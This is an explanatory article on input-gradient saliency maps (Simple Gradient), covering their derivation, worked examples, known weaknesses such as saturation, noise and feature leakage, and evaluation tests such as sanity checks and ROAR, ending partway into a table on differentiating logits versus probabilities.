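# Input-gradient saliency maps: the Simple Gradient method as an explanation and as a training signal

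## What is a gradient saliency map?

A gradient saliency map gives each part of a neural network's input a score for how strongly one of the network's outputs would respond to a tiny change in that part. The parts are pixels in a photograph and words in a sentence. People usually view a photograph's map as a second image of the same size, bright where the response is strong. Researchers use these maps to study why a network gave a particular answer, for instance whether a classifier that labels a photo "dog" depends on the dog or on the lawn behind it. Some also add a term that depends on the map to the training objective, so that the trained network has a map of a chosen kind. The simplest way to compute a map is often called Simple Gradient.

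### Scores, slopes and layers

An image classifier is a function. Its input is a long list of numbers, three per pixel in a colour photo, and its output is one number per class. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. A classifier for the ImageNet challenge, the photo-labelling contest behind much of the early work, has 1,000 outputs. These raw outputs are the logits: scores that can take any value, with the highest one marking the predicted class. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total,

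$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}},$$

so that two logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The classes share a denominator, which means that the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the logit for "cat" fell. A map of the logit and a map of the probability can therefore differ.

A network computes logits from pixels through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope 0 for negative ones, with a corner at zero. Softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, rounds off this corner, and it gets closer to ReLU as the sharpness $\beta$ increases. The rounding is useful for differentiating a gradient a second time, because ReLU's second derivative is zero on both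 sides of the corner. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) replaced ReLU with softplus for this reason when searching for small changes to an image that would alter its saliency map.

A partial derivative is the rate at which a function's output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the vector of all the partial derivatives. Backpropagation computes it with the chain rule, working backward from the output and multiplying derivatives layer by layer. Ordinary training uses backpropagation to find the gradient of the loss (a number that measures the network's error) with respect to the weights, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. A saliency map instead uses the gradient of an output with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. The two gradients are easy to confuse, and the university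 handout *Saliency Maps* explicitly distinguishes them.

### Why the gradient might measure importance

The standard argument comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who brought the idea to deep image classifiers. They began with a model that has no hidden layers at all. Write the image as one long vector $I$, and let the score for class $c$ be

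$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c.$$

Each pixel $i$ has one weight, $w_i$. Raising the pixel by $\delta$ changes the score by $w_i\delta$, whatever the rest of the image contains. So the size of the weight is a reasonable measure of how much the pixel matters to the class.

A deep network offers no such weight, since the effect of one pixel depends on all the others. But close to any particular image $I_0$ the network behaves almost like a linear model, and the first-order Taylor expansion gives that linear model exactly:

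$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^\top (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

With the constants combined into a single $b$, the right-hand side becomes $w^\top I + b$, which is the linear model again with the gradient as its weights. The absolute value of each entry in $w$ then ranks the pixels. Each image has its own $w$. Captum's *attribution algorithms*, the guide to a software library of explanation methods, still introduces saliency in these terms.

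Simonyan and colleagues also gave a second interpretation, in which the pixels with large derivatives are the ones that need to change least to move the score most. They added that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. This expectation is a guess about networks and photographs, and the Taylor expansion doesn't support it, because the expansion only describes the function very near $I_0$. Only experiments can show whether the pixels with large derivatives lie on the object.

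A greyscale image has one gradient entry per pixel, so the map is the absolute values laid out in rows and columns. For colour images, "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" takes the largest of the three channels' absolute values at each pixel, but other methods combine the channels differently.

The gradient takes little computation because backpropagation finds every partial derivative in one backward pass. Nudging each input value separately would require rerunning the network 150,528 times for a single photo. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) counts the plain gradient as one unit of computation and two popular related methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, as fifty each. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank reference image, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the input.

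### A gradient by hand

Take a network with two inputs, one hidden ReLU unit and one output score:

$$z = 2x_1 - x_2, \qquad h = \max(z, 0), \qquad S = 3h.$$

At the input $(1,\ 0.5)$, the forward pass gives $z = 1.5$, $h = 1.5$ and $S = 4.5$. In the backward pass, the score rises by 3 for each unit of $h$. The ReLU has slope 1 here because $z$ is positive, so the score also rises by 3 for each unit of $z$. The hidden unit multiplies $x_1$ by 2 and $x_2$ by −1, so the input gradient is $(6, -3)$. We can check the first component by raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.01. The score becomes 4.56, an increase of 0.06, which is six times the change in $x_1$. The absolute values of the gradient are 6 and 3, so in the map, the first input is twice as important as the second.

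The input $(0.2,\ 1)$ gives $z = -0.6$, where the ReLU's output and slope are both zero, so both entries of the gradient are zero. With softplus and $\beta = 1$ in place of the ReLU, the slope at $-0.6$ is about 0.35 and the gradient is roughly $(2.1, -1.1)$. With $\beta = 10$, the gradient shrinks to $(0.015, -0.007)$, which is close to the ReLU gradient.

Simonyan and colleagues compared the plain gradient layer by layer with an older visualisation method, the deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus, and found that the two differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation passes the signal back wherever the unit's input was positive on the forward pass. The deconvolutional network passes back the positive part of the returning signal, regardless of the forward pass. In the second example above, the returning signal is 3, so the deconvolutional rule would produce $(6, -3)$, even though the score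 at that point does not respond to small changes in either input. The result is therefore not the derivative of anything the network computes there.

### Origins, and a contest in 2013

Gradient explanations were used before deep networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined an "explanation vector" as the gradient of a class probability at the input being explained. They kept the sign, so a positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the class more likely. Their models were Gaussian process classifiers, nearest-neighbour rules and support vector machines. The last two do not directly supply a smooth probability, so the researchers fitted a smooth model to imitate the labels these classifiers assigned and differentiated that model instead.

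Baehrens and colleagues' best test was in chemistry. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations, describing each one by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed explanation vectors for another 4,512. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient, nine of the ten already known to be toxic came out near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The five known to be detoxifying had a mean rank of 138. The vectors also captured a local exception. Epoxides generally make a molecule mutagenic, but not if it is a steroid, and in steroids the gradient for epoxides was just below zero. Few later saliency maps could be checked against such well-established knowledge. Baehrens and colleagues also acknowledged that the vector is zero where the probability is flat or at its peak, so it explains nothing there.

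They placed their method within sensitivity analysis, the general study of how outputs respond to inputs. Other fields arrived at the same quantity independently. Weather forecasters compute "adjoint sensitivity" by propagating the sensitivity of one forecast value back to the initial conditions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats saliency as the machine-learning counterpart of that calculation. It keeps the sign so that a forecaster can check, for example, whether deepening a low-pressure system increases the predicted winds, as it should.

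Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where an entry had to name the object in a photo and draw a box around it, with five guesses allowed. They had trained their network on class labels alone, without boxes. For each guess, they took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background's. They ran a standard colour-segmentation algorithm from those samples, then drew a box around the largest connected region. The error was 46.4%. The winner, OverFeat, was trained on box labels and had an error of 29.9%. It was the only other entry listed for the task in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*. The maps still did better than an older method that used boxes, with which the same Oxford group had an error of 50.0% on the same data a year earlier.

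The localisation result was good for a network trained without location labels, and it showed that the gradient carries information about where objects are. It is weaker evidence that the map explains the classification. The boxes depended partly on colour segmentation, which was used because the map might cover only the most discriminative part of an object. A well-placed box also does not show which pixels the class score depended on.

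Other methods have since replaced this approach for finding objects. The Oxford group won the next year's contest with a 25.3% error by training the network to predict bounding boxes, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) describes. Researchers who still work from image labels alone now use other methods too. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) reports 75.6% top-5 localisation accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. It computes the map without input gradients, using a small trained module on top of a frozen vision transformer.

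### One name, several recipes

The definition of "simple gradient" varies slightly between papers. Ghorbani and colleagues take the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit and divide it by its sum, so that the scores for each image add up to one. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the absolute derivative without that division. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) keeps the sign and differentiates the softmax probability of the true label.

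Text requires a further choice, because a network represents each word as a vector of many numbers (its embedding), and the gradient for that vector has to be reduced to one score. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) starts from what it calls the simple gradient and tries two ways of doing this: the gradient's length, which is never negative, and its dot product with the embedding, which can be negative. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021) sums the absolute values and reports each word's share of the sentence total. The *simple_gradient* module in the AllenNLP language toolkit differentiates the loss and normalises the result. The toolkit's paper, *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), calls the method Vanilla Gradient.

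Other libraries use different names for this method. Captum's version is called "Saliency" and returns absolute values by default. tf-keras-vis has "Vanilla Saliency", which also normalises the map by default, and PyHealth, a library for medical models, has a "basic gradient" that takes the maximum over colour channels.

For the small network above, these conventions turn the same gradient into $(6, -3)$, $(6, 3)$ or $(0.67, 0.33)$. The first shows the direction and strength of each input's effect, the second only the strength, and the third only the relative strength, so it no longer shows whether the score was steep or nearly flat. All these conventions start from the plain derivative at the given input, with no noisy copies, reference image or altered backward rule. Gong and colleagues keep the sign in their definition of the simple gradient, while Ghorbani and colleagues take the absolute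 value, as Simonyan and colleagues did for their maps.

### Inspecting a map and training on it

Most people compute a saliency map to inspect an existing network. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives an example. He put a small white square in the corner of every automobile photo in a cat-or-automobile training set. The resulting classifier scored 98.0% on test photos with the square and 63.0% on photos without it. On the marked photos, its saliency map peaked inside the square 96% of the time, compared with 0% for a second network trained without the square. The map exposed the first network's reliance on the square, but computing it did not change the weights, so the fault remained.

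Simonyan and colleagues end their paper with a plan to "incorporate the image-specific saliency maps into learning formulations", that is, to let the map influence the network's weights. Gong and colleagues describe two ways to get a less noisy map. One is to clean up the map after computing it, but the cleaned map then matches the network's real gradient less closely. In one of their examples, sparsifying the map cut its score for fidelity to that gradient by more than 82%. The other way is to keep the definition of the map and train a network whose plain gradient is less noisy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also takes this second approach, combining a smoothing step inside the network with adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered slightly to raise the loss.

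To illustrate the second route with the two-input network, suppose the score should not depend on $x_2$. Someone inspecting the map would only note that the entry for $x_2$ is −3, whereas someone training with it would add the square of that entry, 9, to the loss and run gradient descent on the weights. One step of size 0.01 on this term alone moves the weight on $x_2$ from −1 to −0.82 and the output weight from 3 to 2.94, which shrinks the entry from −3 to about −2.41. The score at $(1,\ 0.5)$ also changes, from 4.5 to about 4.67, because the map and the predictions come from the same weights.

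## What does an input gradient say about a prediction, and what does it miss?

An input gradient gives the exact rate at which the output changes with each input. People who look at a saliency map often want to know instead how much each input contributed to the output. These two quantities can rank the inputs in opposite orders, even in models that aren't deep networks.

### Sensitivity and contribution

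The model $f = 3a + 0.5b$ outputs 5.3 at $a = 0.1$ and $b = 10$. Its gradient is $(3,\ 0.5)$, so a Simple Gradient map scores $a$ six times as high as $b$. But $a$ contributes only 0.3 of the output, while $b$ contributes 5. Both rankings are correct, because raising $a$ by 0.01 moves the output six times as far as raising $b$ by 0.01, but setting $b$ to zero lowers the output far more than setting $a$ to zero.

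The gradient's ranking also depends on the choice of units. If we measure $b$ in tens, its value becomes 1 and its coefficient becomes 5, so the gradient now ranks $b$ first. This matters a lot for a table that mixes ages with incomes, but little for photographs, where all pixels share one scale. The contribution doesn't change with the units, but it depends on what we count as the absence of a feature. If $b$ is 10 for nearly everyone, 10 may be a more sensible baseline than 0, and relative to 10, $b$ contributes nothing.

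Papers use different terms for this distinction. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the rates "local attribution" and the contributions "global attribution", and puts the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues in the local group. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which is about text models, calls the rates "sensitivity" and the contributions "saliency", so in its terms a gradient saliency map measures sensitivity rather than saliency.

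*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) includes a regression example in which three features had linear effects. The gradient scored each of them at almost exactly 1 for every data point. A data point with a tiny value of a feature therefore got nearly the same score as one with a huge value, even though the feature contributed very different amounts to the two predictions.

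*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proved that a saliency map can't, in general, have two desirable properties at once. The first is that the map stays the same within any region where the network is linear, as a linear model's weights do. The second is completeness, which means that the output can be computed from the map and the input. These conflict because a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and one constant, while a map has only $D$ entries. For example, the models $3a + 0.5b$ and $3a + 0.5b + 100$ have the same gradient everywhere, so the gradient doesn't capture the 100. A deep network has such a constant, called a bias, in nearly every unit.

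### Where the function goes flat

A second gap appears when the output stops responding. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the map gives $x$ a score of zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation. Softmax also causes it, because a probability close to 1 is nearly flat even if the logit is still increasing.

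Sundararajan and colleagues turned the complaint into a requirement, which they called Sensitivity(a). If an input and a reference input differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The name is confusing because the gradient, the standard measure of sensitivity, violates the requirement.

Srinivas and Fleuret took another way out. For a ReLU network, the output splits exactly into a part for the inputs and a part for the biases:

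$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b.$$

In the saturated example at $x = 2$, this assigns the full output of 1 to the constant in front and nothing to $x$. This correctly describes the arithmetic near $x = 2$, but it doesn't show whether $x$ mattered.

### Three modified gradients

The simplest repair multiplies each gradient entry by the input value:

$$\text{gradient times input:}\quad x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

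For $3a + 0.5b$ this gives 0.3 and 5, the true contributions, and takes only one extra multiplication. In a ReLU network without biases the scores add up to the output, but with biases they may not. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the method still fails on the saturated example, since 2 times 0 is 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues noted in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that if black has the value 0, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Multiplying by the image also adds the image's own edges to the map, which makes it look sharper whether or not the gradient had any edges in it.

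Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by following a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image:

$$\text{Integrated Gradients:}\quad (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the saturated example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the integral is one half and the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. In general, the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per image, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, and somebody has to choose the baseline.

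A less obvious drawback of Integrated Gradients is that its scores may not reflect how sensitive the output is to each input at the point being explained. Srinivas and Fleuret built a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With the baseline at zero, Integrated Gradients scores the point $(1.5,\ 1.5)$ as $(2.5,\ 3.5)$ and the point $(4,\ 4)$ as $(10,\ 6)$. It ranks $x_2$ higher at the first point and $x_1$ higher at the second, although the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ at both. The scores correctly describe how the output built up from zero, but at the first point they would mislead someone who wants to know which input to adjust next.

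SmoothGrad, with its $n$ noisy copies of the input, is aimed at a different defect, the speckled look of raw maps:

$$\text{SmoothGrad:}\quad \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps best with noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. The average still measures sensitivity, so it ranks $a$ above $b$ in the linear model. At $x = 2$ in the saturated model, only the rare noisy copies that land below 1 contribute a nonzero slope.

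| Method | $3a + 0.5b$ at $(0.1,\ 10)$ | $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$ | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | (0.3, 5) | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | (0.3, 5) | 1 | 20 to 300 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.5$ | (3, 0.5) | about 0.02 | 10 to 50 |

### Why raw maps look noisy

The raw gradient map of a photograph is usually a scatter of bright specks, denser around the object but with many elsewhere. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The network may depend on scattered pixels, in which case the map accurately reflects a strange function. Or the derivative may change so quickly with small changes to the image that its value at any single input means little.

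They had some direct evidence for the second explanation. They moved one image such a short way in a random direction that the first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel still swung widely, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border between two pieces. Ordinary training optimizes for correct outputs and does nothing to keep these jumps small.

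The gradient can point in different directions at two inputs that produce the same output. For example, let $f = \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1) + x_2$, and move $x_1$ from −0.1 to 0.1 while lowering $x_2$ by 0.1. The output is the same before and after, for any sharpness $\beta$. With $\beta = 100$, which is nearly a ReLU, the gradient goes from about $(0,\ 1)$ to about $(1,\ 1)$, a turn of 45 degrees. In the first map $x_1$ appears irrelevant, and in the second it appears as important as $x_2$. With $\beta = 1$, the gradient goes from $(0.475,\ 1)$ to $(0.525,\ 1)$, a turn of just over 2 degrees.

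Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, put this into a theorem. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, the gradient turns quickly. Write $n(p)$ for the gradient at $p$ divided by its own length, so that only its direction counts. For a softplus network, and two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface in a neighbourhood where the gradient never gets too small,

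$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two inputs.

With $C$ and $d$ fixed, halving $\beta$ halves the bound on how much the map can change. A ReLU network is the limit of ever larger $\beta$, where the bound grows without limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The distance $d$ also matters, because on a crumpled surface the path between two points can be far longer than the straight line. Two images that look alike may then have very different maps even at a moderate $\beta$. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the change, and since two directions can differ by at most 2, it is uninformative once $\beta C d$ exceeds 2.

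A follow-up, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020), removed the condition that the output stay the same. It bounded the change in the map by the length of any path between the two inputs times the largest size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian's size depends on the second derivative of softplus, which is at most $\beta/4$, and on the layers' weights, so smaller weights give a tighter bound. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, adding random noise of 0.5 to 2.5% of the pixel range lowered accuracy only mildly. Yet this noise, without any search for special inputs, was enough that the maps no longer looked much like the originals.

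### Smoother maps of a different function

The bound suggests a fix, which the 2019 paper calls β-smoothing. After training, this method replaces the ReLUs with softplus, with $\beta$ around 1, to compute the gradient, but keeps the original network for the predictions. It takes one forward and one backward pass. For a network with a single layer, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the result matches what SmoothGrad would give if it averaged over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, with nearly Gaussian noise. For deeper networks, they only observed that the two maps look similar.

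However, the map now describes the softplus network, while the prediction came from the ReLU network. In the two-input network of the previous section, the ReLU gradient at $(0.2,\ 1)$ was zero, but the softplus gradient was about $(2.1,\ -1.1)$. The smoothed map would show both inputs as important at a point where small changes to either don't change the ReLU network's output.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tried to measure how much smoothing reduces a map's faithfulness to the network. They attribute the specks in a raw map to sharp transitions in the network, which are a real part of the function it computes. This view is closer to the explanation that Smilkov and colleagues did not favour. They split a map into spatial frequencies, where high frequencies mean fine grain, and use the average frequency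 as their measure of complexity. The "explanation gap" is meant to be the difference between the gradient of the real network and the gradient of the smoothed function that a method implicitly substitutes for it. Nobody can write that smoothed function down for most methods, so they use the change in average frequency as a stand-in for the gap.

On a plain convolutional ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the raw gradient had an average frequency of 0.390 in the paper's units. SmoothGrad lowered this to 0.286, a gap of 0.104 from the raw gradient. GradCAM, a popular method that builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, had an average frequency of 0.293, a gap of 0.097. When the same architecture was trained with softplus at $\beta = 0.9$ from the start, the raw gradient itself had an average frequency of 0.202, with no gap, which is one reason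 for interest in getting cleaner maps through training. The trade-off between lowering the frequency and staying close to the raw gradient is much weaker in a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, where SmoothGrad changed the average frequency only from 0.222 to 0.221.

The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition, which is not evidence that it explains predictions well. Two quite different maps can also have the same average frequency. For example, Integrated Gradients has a gap of only 0.007 on the ReLU network, although it measures something different from the gradient and can reverse the gradient's ranking. The study shows how much the popular methods smooth the gradient, but it can't show whether explanations should be faithful to the gradient.

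### Do the maps depend on the trained network?

The best-known experiments on saliency maps from trained networks test a minimal requirement. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map is meant to explain what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output to the input, and after each step compared the recomputed map with the original. They repeated the test with smaller networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

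The plain gradient map changed, as it should, when the network's layers were randomized from the top down. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals at every ReLU on the backward pass and produces the sharpest maps, showed no change however many layers were randomized. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fell in between. The positive and negative signs in their maps were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the test photo stayed visible through many more steps because the image is a factor in both formulas.

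A second test shuffled the training labels instead of altering the network. Large networks can memorise random labels, and the ones in this test exceeded 95% accuracy on the training set but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

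Adebayo and colleagues also showed why outlines in a saliency map are weak evidence about the network. In a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are switched on. These units are all in the same state in an even patch of the image but not along an edge, so edges show up in the map whatever the filter is. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, also produces images that look strikingly like some saliency maps.

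Passing the weight-randomisation test is only weak evidence that the gradient is a good explanation. For a linear model, the gradient equals the weights, so randomising the weights must change it. A pass shows that the map depends on the weights, but not whether it highlights the right pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the gradient passes only partly, since randomising the output layer's bias changes every score but leaves the gradient unchanged.

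*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the weight randomisation test itself, finding that its outcome depends on the data. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which decided the label, so a map of the trained network ought to look different from a map of a random one. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, and the paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) instead modified gradient times input until the leftover outlines disappeared, which improves the test score but may not improve the explanation. The outcome also depends on the model. When *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) ran one method across several object detectors, the maps for one of them failed to change. The test remains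 a routine check for new methods, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Removing pixels and training again

A drop in accuracy after deleting the pixels a map marks as important doesn't show that the map is right, because deleting any pixels hurts the classifier. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photo with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new network trained on photos damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information had survived, and the first network had failed because it had never seen such images.

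Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", therefore damages both the training and the test images and starts the training over. They ranked the pixels of every image by each method, blanked out the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, trained five networks from scratch on each version and recorded the average accuracy. A good ranking removes what matters, so lower accuracy is better. Here are the results with 90% removed, in per cent:

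| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |

The gradient did worse than picking pixels at random, and far worse on the bird photos. But Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient, which puts strongly negative entries at the bottom. When they squared the entries first, the gradient did slightly better than random. Squaring gives the same ranking as the absolute values that Simple Gradient uses, so this second result is the one that applies to Simple Gradient. It is still poor for a method with full access to the network's weights.

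The last row of the table is surprising, and Hooker and colleagues say they don't know why squaring and averaging work so well together. They did notice that this method tends to blank out whole objects, while the others remove pixels spread over the image. This may explain much of the result, because neighbouring pixels in a photo carry nearly the same information. A new network can fill in scattered holes from the pixels around them, but it can't fill in a missing bird. If so, the test partly favours methods whose top-ranked pixels are clumped together.

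Srinivas and Fleuret's more basic objection is that the retrained network is a different network. It may learn from parts of the image that the original ignored, in which case good accuracy after the removal is not evidence against the map. Hooker and colleagues accept that the networks differ, but reply that a ranking that causes a sharp drop in accuracy very likely picks out something the original used. This reply supports the test's good scores more than its bad ones, but the bad scores do recur. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran the test on CIFAR-10 with a small network, and Integrated Gradients again did badly, despite the axioms it satisfies.

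### Do large gradients mark the right features?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked pixels by the size of the predicted class's logit gradient, as Simple Gradient does. They then made two versions of each dataset, one with only the top $k$% of pixels and one with only the bottom $k$%, and trained a new network on each. If large gradients mark the pixels that matter, the network trained on the top pixels should be more accurate. With a random ranking, the difference in accuracy is zero on average.

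For a small fully connected network on photos of house numbers, the difference was positive at every $k$ below 100%. On Fashion MNIST, it was mostly no better than random. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. The objection about retraining applies here too, but both sides of the comparison are retrained the same way, so retraining can't easily explain the sign of the difference.

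With natural photos, nobody knows which pixels the original network used, so some researchers have built images where the answer is known. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs into scenes such as bedrooms, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, and raised the scene network's accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%. A saliency map that highlights the dog for the scene network is therefore a false positive. Some methods produced many more false positives than others. According to Shah and colleagues' summary of the results, the plain gradient produced fewer than several more elaborate methods.

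Input gradients did worse on BlockMNIST, a dataset that Shah and colleagues built. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in either the top or bottom half, chosen at random, and a meaningless square pattern in the other half. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they evidently relied on the digit, yet the gradient maps highlighted both halves. When the digit was always in the top half, the maps highlighted only the digit.

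Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for cases where the map for one image also marks places where the evidence sits in other images. They proved a version of it for a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their setting, the input has $d$ blocks. The label appears in one block, chosen at random from the first half, and the rest hold only slight noise. If gradient descent converges, it ends at a classifier with the largest possible margin, and there is such a classifier whose gradient has the same size in all of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the rest. Its map correctly leaves out the blocks that never contain the label, but doesn't show which of the others contains it in a given input. In an experiment with ten blocks, a trained network of width 10,000 had its gradient spread equally over the five blocks where the label could appear.

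Such a map may accurately show the network's sensitivity. A network that has to find a digit in either half must be sensitive to strokes in both, and the gradient measures that sensitivity. The mistake is to read the map as a list of what this prediction was based on. This is the same problem as with $3a + 0.5b$, but here multiplying by the input doesn't fix it, because the pattern in the other half is not blank.

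It also helps explain why the gradient focuses on the object that decides the label in some composite images but not in others. In the two-object tasks of *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the plain gradient focused on that object, much as it did when Shah and colleagues kept the digit in one place. The result also depends on training. Adversarially trained networks with the same architectures and the same near-perfect accuracy on BlockMNIST had gradients that highlighted the digit and not the pattern, wherever the digit was.

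## Does it matter which output is differentiated?

Some of the maps described so far are gradients of a logit, some of a probability and some of the loss. For some pairs of these outputs, the gradients differ only in length. But the gradient of a single logit can point in a different direction from the others, and it can change even when none of the classifier's predictions do.

### Two classes

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, $z = S_1 - S_2$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{S_1}$ gives the probability of class 1,

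$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2} = p(1-p).$$

By the chain rule, the input gradient of the probability is therefore

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z.$$

Dividing by $p$ gives the gradient of the log-probability, $\nabla \log p = (1-p)\nabla z$. For class 2, whose probability is $1-p$, the same steps give $\nabla\log(1-p) = -p\,\nabla z$. The two log-probabilities together have the gradient

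$$\nabla\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\nabla z.$$

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used this sum to train networks not to respond to inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant. The paper reports that log-probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing over the classes was slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone, perhaps because of discontinuities near the decision boundary. The formulas contain such a discontinuity. When $z$ falls below zero, the predicted class changes and the gradient of its log-probability jumps from $0.5\nabla z$ to $-0.5\nabla z$, while the gradient of the sum passes smoothly through zero.

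The table shows the factor that multiplies $\nabla z$ for an undecided model ($z = 0$, $p = 0.5$) and a confident one ($z = 4$, $p \approx 0.982$).

| Output | Factor | At $z = 0$ | At $z = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
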